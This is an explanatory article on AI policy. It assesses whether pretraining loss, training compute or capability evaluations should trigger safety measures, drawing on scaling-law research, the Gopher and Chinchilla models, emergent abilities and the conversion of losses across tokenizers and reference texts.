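# Pretraining loss, training compute and capability evaluations as triggers for AI safety measures

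## Safety triggers and pretraining loss

In AI policy, a safety trigger is a measured event that obliges a model's developer to take a safety measure, such as reporting the model to a government, testing it for dangerous abilities, guarding it better against theft, or halting work on it. Most triggers rest on a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Choosing the quantity is the hard part. Laws have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. AI companies' own policies rely more on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Another option is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which developers already track throughout training.

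The choice matters because a trigger that fires too late leaves a dangerous model unexamined while people use or steal it, and one that fires too early makes developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary tests and regulators spend scarce staff time reading the results. Some error is unavoidable, because risk rises gradually while a threshold is a single line, and because a rule has to use what people can measure, even where that captures only part of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit the pace of development. Any such law has to state which models it covers, and from what point.

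### The jobs a trigger can do

A trigger may determine whom a rule covers, when a developer has to test, or which safeguards a model needs, and a measure that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another. A measure used to decide coverage should be easy to calculate and available early. A company planning a large training run wants to know beforehand whether the law applies to it, and a duty to secure the model during training is useless if it takes effect only after training has ended. A measure used to time tests should change as the model improves, so that a developer can tell when the last results are out of date. A measure used to choose safeguards should be linked as closely as possible to harm, because a false alarm can cause months of delay and a miss can lead to the release of a model that helps someone build a weapon.

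*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) offers a rule of thumb that crude proxies for risk should trigger only light, provisional measures, with more burdensome ones reserved for better proxies. It recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and relying mainly on capability evaluations to choose safeguards. It calls it misguided to debate which of the two is better. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute and capability evaluations the same roles. In principle, it favors basing decisions on estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm, but it considers such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision.

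How good a measure pretraining loss must be depends on how it is used. It might replace compute as the first filter, determine when a developer tests a model again, or replace the capability evaluations themselves. Replacing the evaluations would require a much better measure than the other two uses.

### Three candidate measures

Training compute is an input that a developer can calculate from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. It is also a single number that means the same thing for every company. Legislators chose it mainly for these reasons. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Heim and Koessler, compute can serve as a proxy for danger because it correlates with loss, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. Each correlation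 is imperfect and the errors add up, so they call compute a very crude proxy.

Capability evaluations start much closer to the end of that chain. To check whether a model could help criminals break into computers, one can test how well it finds flaws in software. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of this approach, since each ties stronger security and deployment controls to defined levels of capability. But good tests take a lot of work, and a model that fails one may still have the ability. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers a great deal.

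Pretraining loss lies between compute and capability evaluations, and is closer to risk than compute is. It measures a result of training, so it reflects whether the developer used the compute well. But it is still a technical metric. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* distinguishes a model's "performance", meaning its loss, from its "capabilities", meaning the concrete tasks it can complete in the world. A loss of 1.9 does not by itself show which tasks a model can complete. Anyone using it as a trigger has to show that models with that loss can do certain things that models with a higher loss cannot.

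### Tests for comparing them

Four tests help to compare these measures. The first is robustness, or whether the number still tracks capability when developers change their methods. The second is gameability, or whether a developer can shift the number without changing the risk. A company could train a model to do badly on a known benchmark while leaving the underlying skill intact, whereas cutting compute, with methods unchanged, produces a weaker model. The third is verifiability, or whether outsiders can confirm the number. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Some outside confirmation seems necessary, because the California Report warns, based on New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that a policy may fail when firms alone decide whether it applies to them. The fourth is when the number becomes available. Developers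 can estimate compute before training starts and measure loss during training, but they can run evaluations only on a model that already exists.

Heim and Koessler rated a dozen or so possible metrics on similar grounds. Their ratings for the three at issue are these:

| | Training compute | Loss | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
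| Ease of measurement | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | High | Low to medium |
| Verifiability by outsiders | High | Medium | Medium |
| Available before training | Yes | No | No |

By these ratings, loss looks like a good trigger overall. It is as closely tied to risk as evaluations and as hard to evade as compute, although it is available later than compute and is harder to check. The ratings are preliminary, however, and based on judgment rather than measurement. The rating for circumvention may be too favorable, since a developer normally chooses the text on which it measures loss.

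### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model works through a huge body of text in small units called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that might come next. The loss compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct next token)

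where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given all the text before it, and the sum runs over the T tokens.

Suppose a model predicting the three-token sentence "Cats chase mice" gives "Cats" a probability of 0.05 as the opening word, "chase" 0.20 after "Cats", and "mice" 0.50 after "Cats chase". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 0.69. They add up to 5.30, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.77 nats, or 2.55 bits. Lower is better, and a model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero. Since e^(−1.77) is about 0.17, the model did as well as one that gave every correct token a 17 percent chance.

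If the model raises the probability of "mice" to 0.90, the loss falls to 1.57. The formula does not account for what the tokens are about, so an equal gain on the name of a chemical reagent would lower the loss by the same amount.

Developers usually want to measure loss on text held out of training, because a model can memorise text it was trained on. Training loss and held-out loss differ little if training uses each passage only once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a smoothed training loss to estimate the loss on new text. To compare models that divide text into different tokens, developers also need to convert the loss, usually to bits per byte.

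### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute for the standard kind of language model can be approximated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. To make one prediction, the model multiplies and adds once per parameter, which is two operations. Working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the factor of six covers both steps. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

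A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss to quantities like these. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this form to the results:

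L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully foresee what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The law is an empirical regularity and can fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local models whose slopes may differ between training regimes, not as a universal theorem.

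### Gopher and Chinchilla

Two Google DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, used about the same training compute but reached different losses. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. The approximation above gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as the same. Other estimates for Gopher are 5.76 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³, so the difference between the models is within the variation between counting methods.

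The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99 nats, and Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. Relative to Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03 nats, but its smaller amount of training data raises it by 0.09. If Chinchilla did have 17 percent more compute, that would explain only about a fifth of the gap. Developers had been following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they trained Chinchilla to test the idea. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the older advice required about 1.75 times as much compute to reach the same loss for models on the scale of GPT-2, and about four times as much on the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

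The constants themselves are less secure than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding one exponent to 0.28 had added further error. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

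and it puts Gopher at 2.00 and Chinchilla at 1.97, less than half the original gap. The order of the two models survives. It need not do so in other cases, as a third model in the table below shows. This one is hypothetical, with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, ten times its tokens and exactly the same compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Hypothetical small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 7 billion |
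| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.03 |

The small model does better than Gopher under the first fit and worse under the second. Developers now deliberately train small models far past the point that minimises loss for the compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. A model's loss can therefore be higher than the minimum possible for its compute, by design as well as by mistake, and a compute threshold would put all three models on the same side.

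Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make the case for loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They argue that loss is a better guide than compute to how much a model has learned, because the same compute can lead to different losses.

Loss also changes very little as compute grows. The original formula predicts that giving Chinchilla ten times the compute, divided evenly between size and data, would lower its loss from 1.94 to 1.86 nats. To separate models a factor of ten apart in compute, a legislator would have to set a threshold, and trust a measurement, to within a few hundredths of a nat. Forecasting loss is harder still, because the two fits give different predictions. A model with fifteen times Chinchilla's parameters and fifteen times its tokens would reach 1.80 under the original fit but only 1.88 under the re-fit. The re-fit also puts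 the floor at 1.82 (with a standard error of 0.03), so no model of that kind could reach 1.80. A developer can still measure a trained model's loss without any scaling law, but a regulator who has to pick the threshold in advance would be relying on these fitted constants.

Chinchilla was the more capable model in practice. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test documents, although Hoffmann and colleagues caution that some of the test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's training data, since it was four times as large as Gopher's. They put more weight on tasks such as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Part of that gain is due to Chinchilla's improved optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, rather than to its better balance of size and data. Chinchilla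 did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

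## How loss tracks benchmark scores when data and design are fixed

Gopher and Chinchilla are only two models, and they differ in their optimiser as well as their loss. Showing that loss tracks ability requires many models that differ in little besides size and length of training. Du and colleagues trained such a set, and their results are the strongest support for using loss as a trigger.

### One curve for every size

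The three main models have 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller ones were trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three had the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The team saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) about every 43 billion tokens and gave the checkpoints 12 tests, covering six kinds of task in both languages.

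Nothing guaranteed a tidy result. The probability that a model gives to the right answer y to a question x is

p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x))

where ℓ(y|x) is the loss on that answer alone. Hardly any of the tokens behind a model's pretraining loss look like the answer to an exam question, so the average could fall just because the model got better at recipes and football reports. Yet on each test the points for all three models fell on a single curve. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 6-billion-parameter model had the same loss, they scored about the same, although the smaller one had needed more text to get there. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against training compute instead, the models separated into different curves on most of the tests.

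The table gives the rank correlation between loss and score on each test. A value of −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score.

| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | When scores start to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA, −0.996 | NLPCC-KBQA, −0.984 | From the start |
| Choosing the likely next event | HellaSwag, −0.996 | ClozeT, −0.986 | From the start |
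| Reading comprehension | RACE, −0.977 | C3, −0.988 | From the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, −0.978 | CLUEWSC, −0.947 | From the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU, −0.804 | C-Eval, −0.831 | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K, −0.975 | GSM8K in translation, −0.948 | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

These correlations somewhat overstate how useful loss is for predicting scores. Within one training run, loss falls while scores rise, so almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with the scores. The overlap between models of different sizes is better evidence, but it comes from only three runs. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, using 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and evaluated only the finished version of each. Those results also fell largely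 on shared curves.

They then looked at two families of models built by other groups. For Meta's LLaMA, they read losses and scores off the published charts, and most points for the four model sizes followed one trend. However, during the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing in the published charts might explain this, but they could not confirm it without the checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are public, so they measured the loss themselves and again found that scores on each test followed a single curve against loss.

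### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

On the exam questions and word problems, models did no better than chance (about 25 percent on MMLU, which offers four options per question) until their loss fell to about 2.2. Below that, scores climbed. Scores on RACE rose from the beginning even though it also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so the format does not explain the delay. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty does. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires knowledge of subjects such as law or chemistry.

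Researchers call abilities that arrive like this emergent. The term in this sense comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, who applied it to any ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Du and colleagues replace size with loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols,

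score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where the score is rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0, η is the loss at which the ability appears, and f(L) rises as L falls.

The older definition follows from the new one. If the number of training tokens stays fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that an endlessly large model would reach on that much text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability appears when L(N) has come down to η. Subtracting L∞ leaves (N₀/N)^α = η − L∞, and solving for N gives

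N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Models smaller than this score at chance and larger ones do better, which is the pattern that Wei and colleagues saw. But the critical size depends on the amount of training text, because more text lowers L∞. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can show by how much. For a threshold of 2.2, it gives:

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 48 billion | 1.4 × 10²² |
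| 100 billion | 8.9 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.1 billion | 8.9 × 10²¹ |

No model of any size would reach this loss with fewer than about 24 billion tokens. Every row of the table has the same loss, but the required model size varies more than fortyfold and the required compute about threefold. The sizes are only illustrative, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to different text. Their formula predicts a loss of 2.15 for the 6-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained on 250 billion tokens, yet that model still scored close to chance on the exam questions and word problems.

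### The dispute over metrics

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" while continuous ones show steady progress. Suppose a problem has an answer ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time solves about one such problem in a thousand. At 80 percent per token it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. Gradual improvement per token therefore produces a steep rise in the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the more general point that if a hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale, and a benchmark shows only whether that score has passed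 a threshold, the benchmark jumps from 0 to 1 without any jump in the model.

Du and colleagues answered by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Accuracy and both continuous metrics improved on guessing only once loss fell below the same threshold.

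The Brier score fell earlier than that, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Moving from the first approach to the second halves the score, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues make a similar objection to work that found smooth improvement in how well models predict the correct option. Models may also be getting better at predicting the wrong options, and a multiple-choice test requires them to distinguish the correct option from the wrong ones.

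This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams, but it doesn't address GSM8K, where a model has to write out several steps and match the answer exactly, and where the ten-token argument is strongest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where researchers still found a discontinuity after changing the metric. It also criticises the rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size would fall short of their cut-off, although most people would call the last step a leap.

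*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds an experiment that varied only the random starting point of training. Models learned addition and were tested on longer sums. Their results formed separate clusters, even under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. So two models with the same recipe may differ in whether they have the ability, at least for small models and a narrow task. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some jumps could be genuine. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

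A sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score matters for a safety rule even if a continuous measure of the same ability improves smoothly. Someone who wants a working program needs every line to be right, so the jump is a real change in what people can do with the model. But if some continuous measure improves steadily before the jump, a regulator can use it as advance warning and act in time. On MMLU and C-Eval, the continuous measures that Du and colleagues tried did not improve steadily before the jump.

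### Predicting scores in two steps

Developers and regulators want to know what a large model will be able to do before anyone pays to train it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described an early public attempt to predict this, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated it across a thousandfold gap in compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but on some individual problems models got worse with scale before they got better, or the reverse.

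That forecast went straight from compute to score. Two-step prediction puts loss in between. The first step uses a scaling law to predict loss from the number of parameters and tokens, and the second uses a fitted curve to turn loss into a test score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the average error across tests shrinks exponentially as loss falls:

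Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. Fits to small models predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute the large model needed.

Gadre and colleagues averaged scores over 17 of 46 tests, choosing those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models already beat chance by ten points. That is sensible for studying trends, but it excludes tests on which small models show no ability and large ones suddenly succeed. They also warn that individual tests are harder to predict than the average, which matters here because safety rules usually concern individual abilities.

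Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, took on single tests. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models, four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four lengths of training each. Together the small models cost about 1 percent of the compute of the two models whose scores they were meant to predict, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first step has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The second is an S-shaped curve,

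Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

which is flat near chance for weak models, steep in the middle, and flat again as scores approach the maximum. L₀ marks the middle of the climb, and a, b and k set its height, floor and steepness. Bhagia and colleagues predicted both large models to within two points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests. Over all eight tests the average miss was about four points.

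The L in these formulas is mostly narrower than pretraining loss. Bhagia and colleagues usually measured loss on the correct answers to the test itself, per byte of text. General loss on web pages predicted MMLU scores less well, though it was a better predictor for three of the other tests, including both sets of school science questions. They also counted the answer text with the highest probability as the model's choice, rather than asking it to pick A, B, C or D, because the lettered format gives no signal until a model has several billion parameters. So the method worked on versions of the tests in which the ability grows gradually, and the same 16 models would have given a developer almost nothing to extrapolate from in the lettered format.

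### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined Gadre and colleagues' results on all 46 tests. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tests where scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

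Simple extrapolation works on 39 percent of the tests, but loss can also be informative on the others. In the breakthrough group, loss may determine the score very well, even though this can't be seen from the small models' results. Many of the tests with no trend may have been too hard for models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. The tests on which scores fell, or rose and then fell, are worse for a trigger, because on those a lower loss does not reliably mean a more capable model.

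Small differences in procedure can also change how scores track loss. Lourie and his co-authors compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, with some of the same training corpora. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's scores rose and fell as loss changed, while the other's followed a smooth curve. The groups had used different prompts, model design details and numbers of answer options. A regulator who set a loss threshold using one version of a test might have chosen a different threshold using the other.

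Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, question whether loss is needed as an intermediate step. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted scores on 12 tests directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that chance is zero on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are fitted for each test. On models larger than any used for fitting, this law's predictions had an average relative error of 2.0 percent, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of two-step prediction. The two-step versions often fit the smaller models more closely but predicted the larger ones less accurately, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors in the first step growing in the second.

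This result gives only limited support for compute over loss, because Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with the same recipe and 20 tokens per parameter. Under those conditions compute almost completely determines loss, so the experiment could not have produced two models like Gopher and Chinchilla, which used similar compute but reached different losses. The result also concerns forecasts, in which loss must first be predicted from compute. A trigger based on the measured loss of a finished or partly trained model avoids the errors of that step. In the same data, loss and similar measures accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in scores. The forecasts also depended on having models that beat chance by at least five points, since the law was fitted only to those.

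The newest experiments help to explain why Du and colleagues found such regular curves even though most of the 46 tests looked irregular. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of small models, with 4 million to 268 million parameters, on one corpus. They randomly varied the training settings and, in some runs, the network's width and depth. Models with equal loss again had similar scores on six multiple-choice tests, but the curve linking loss to score was "not always predictable or even monotonic". When the data are fixed, there is therefore good evidence that models with equal loss have roughly equal ability, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the ability that goes with a loss no model has yet reached.

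Much of the other recent work tries to extract more information from a model's predictions than the average loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that losses on held-out text are enough to fit scores on 14 popular benchmarks with low error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) disputes the usual assumption that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. Its method uses the loss on each token, together with the model's earlier test scores.

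Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead measure how well a model predicts each step of solutions written by experts, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most. During a training run, forecasts from these measures over an 18-fold increase in compute had roughly half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. Across 18 finished reasoning models from six families, the measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true scores on hard science, mathematics and programming tests, against 0.36 for loss on general web text. The 18 models differ in training data and in what their developers did after pretraining, so the low correlation for loss does not contradict Du and colleagues. But it suggests that a developer who wants to follow one particular ability should measure loss on expert work in that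 area. This requires someone to choose the ability and collect the solutions beforehand, which removes some of the simplicity that made loss attractive.

### Where a rule could draw the line

Suppose a regulator had wanted extra tests for any model able to do GSM8K-style mathematics, and all developers had used Du and colleagues' corpus and design. A loss threshold of 2.2 would have worked well because it would have caught both a small model after long training and a large one after short training, which no single compute threshold does. The regulator would still have had to decide how much ability should trigger the tests. Scores start to rise above chance at a loss of 2.2, but a model at that point still gets nearly every problem wrong. A regulator concerned only with competent models would use a lower threshold, read off the curve, while one that wanted time for testing before the ability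 arrived would use a threshold slightly above 2.2.

The regulator could set the threshold at a loss of 2.2 only because models had already crossed it. Among Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, scores on eight of the tests rose as loss fell, but scores on MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K stayed flat. Nothing in those flat scores indicated that they would start to rise at 2.2, or at all. Somebody who had seen only these models could not have chosen the threshold. It became visible only in the models trained on trillions of tokens, which already had the ability.

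The formula gives each ability its own threshold loss, η, so knowing where one ability emerges does not show where others will emerge below 2.2. The four tests did share a threshold, but Du and colleagues give no reason to expect the next group of abilities to emerge together or at any particular loss. They say larger models are not guaranteed to have new tipping points, but they cannot rule them out. Their largest model took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, so their shared curves stop well short of the models that most concern legislators.

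For abilities that nobody has yet seen, loss is more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding what a model can do. A rule could require a new round of tests each time loss fell by a set amount. A step of 0.05 nats corresponds to four to five times as much compute at Chinchilla's scale, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A new ability could go unnoticed for at most one step if the tests were able to detect it. Smaller steps would shorten the delay but require more rounds of testing and even finer measurements of loss.

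## What changes when the data, tokenizer or architecture changes

Du and colleagues held the training data, tokenizer and architecture fixed, but a law has to cover developers who use different ones. A threshold of 2.2 nats is useful to a regulator only if models from different companies have roughly the same capabilities at that loss.

### Correcting for the tokenizer

Loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. A long token contains more text than a short one and is harder to predict, so a model with long tokens has a higher loss even if it predicts a whole document equally well. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it (one per letter in plain English):

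bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

L is the loss in nats per token, and dividing by ln 2, or 0.693, converts nats to bits.

One developer's tokenizer averages 4.4 bytes per token, so it splits a 44,000-byte document into 10,000 tokens. If the model's loss is 2.00 nats per token, the total over the document is 20,000 nats, and the formula gives 2.00 / (0.693 × 4.4) = 0.656 bits per byte. A rival's model gives the document the same probability, and so the same total loss, but its tokenizer averages 3.5 bytes per token and produces 12,571 tokens. Its loss is then 1.59 nats per token, but still 0.656 bits per byte. A law that covered models with a loss below 1.80 nats per token would apply only to the rival's model, although both models predict the document equally well. The gap of 0.41 nats is many times larger than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla, which was about 0.05.

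The correction seems to work in practice. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained models using two tokenizers, with vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the answers to test questions. The choice of tokenizer changed this relation only slightly when loss was measured in bits per byte. One family of models published by another group deviated noticeably from the relation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this.

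A law would still have to specify the language of the test text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so a threshold set on English text cannot be used for Chinese. The law would also have to specify how much earlier text the model may see, because prediction gets easier with more context.

### Choosing a common reference text

Bits per byte does not help if developers measure loss on different documents. Some text is more predictable, so a company whose own held-out documents are repetitive will report a low loss. Du and colleagues concede that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring every model on one public validation set, using perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) adjusted for vocabulary size.

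Measuring every model's loss on the same text would put all developers on the same scale, but it would favor some of them, because a model better predicts text that resembles its training data. A public text can also leak into training data, so some rules might need a secret one.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results show how much loss depends on the choice of text. They trained three 417-million-parameter models with the Llama architecture, each on about 8 billion tokens from a different corpus: FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value; C4, an older and less selective web collection; and the uncopyrighted part of the Pile. They measured each model's loss on the same five reference texts. The losses below are probably in nats per token, judging by their size.

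| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on RefinedWeb | Loss on the Pile | Average over five texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.89 | 3.58 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.05 | 3.58 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.77 | 2.75 | 3.41 |

The three models are the same size and were trained with about the same compute. On RefinedWeb, a web dataset that none of them was trained on, their losses are within 0.08 of each other. On FineWeb-Edu, the model trained on that dataset has a loss 0.39 lower than the next-best model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model of this size would need about 15 times the compute to lower its loss by that much. On the Pile, the model trained on the Pile has a loss 1.14 lower than the next-best model.

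Averaging over several texts does not solve the problem, because the ranking still depends partly on which texts are included. The Pile-trained model has the best average in the table, but only because the Pile is one of the five texts. Without the Pile, its average is 3.57, the worst of the three, against 3.46 for the C4 model and 3.50 for the FineWeb-Edu model. A text that no developer trained on would be fairest, but one is hard to find because RefinedWeb, C4 and FineWeb-Edu all draw on the same public crawl of the web.

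### Converting one loss into another

If losses on different texts were related in a regular way, a regulator could convert between them. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for such relations. They trained 528 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. One corpus was entirely code and others were mostly web pages. The losses followed what they call a shifted power law:

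L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values they could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Under the law, the avoidable part of one loss is proportional to a power of the avoidable part of the other.

The first comparison is between models that have the same number of parameters and training tokens but were trained on different corpora, with each model's loss measured on its own corpus. κ was between 0.88 and 1.13, so the relation between the losses was nearly a straight line. K varied much more, from 0.55 to 1.72. If κ is 1 and K is 0.55, a fall of 0.10 nats on one corpus corresponds to a fall of 0.055 on the other. Under a rule that required new tests each time loss fell by 0.05 nats, one developer would have to test almost twice as often as another for the same growth in model size and data.

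Brandfonbrener and colleagues converted a scaling law from one corpus to another using only eight models trained on the new corpus. The converted law explained about 99 percent of the variation in loss across all 88 models on the new corpus, nearly as much as a law fitted to all 88. Laws fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45 and 98 percent. The relations between losses also held for models trained with 20 times the compute of any used in the fitting. A regulator could in principle ask developers to train a few small models to estimate the conversion. But all the models in this study had the same architecture and training recipe, and the method converts losses, not abilities.

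The same form of law also relates a single model's loss on its training corpus to its loss on another text. E₁ is then the loss that an unlimited model trained only on the first corpus would have on the other text, and this can be well above what training on that text directly would achieve. For models trained on web pages and tested on code, κ was above 1, so their predictions of code improved less and less as they became very good at English. On multiple-choice questions κ was usually below 1, so equal falls in pretraining loss brought larger and larger falls in the loss on the correct answers. A regulator who spaces tests at equal steps in pretraining loss should therefore expect results on such questions to change more between tests as models improve.

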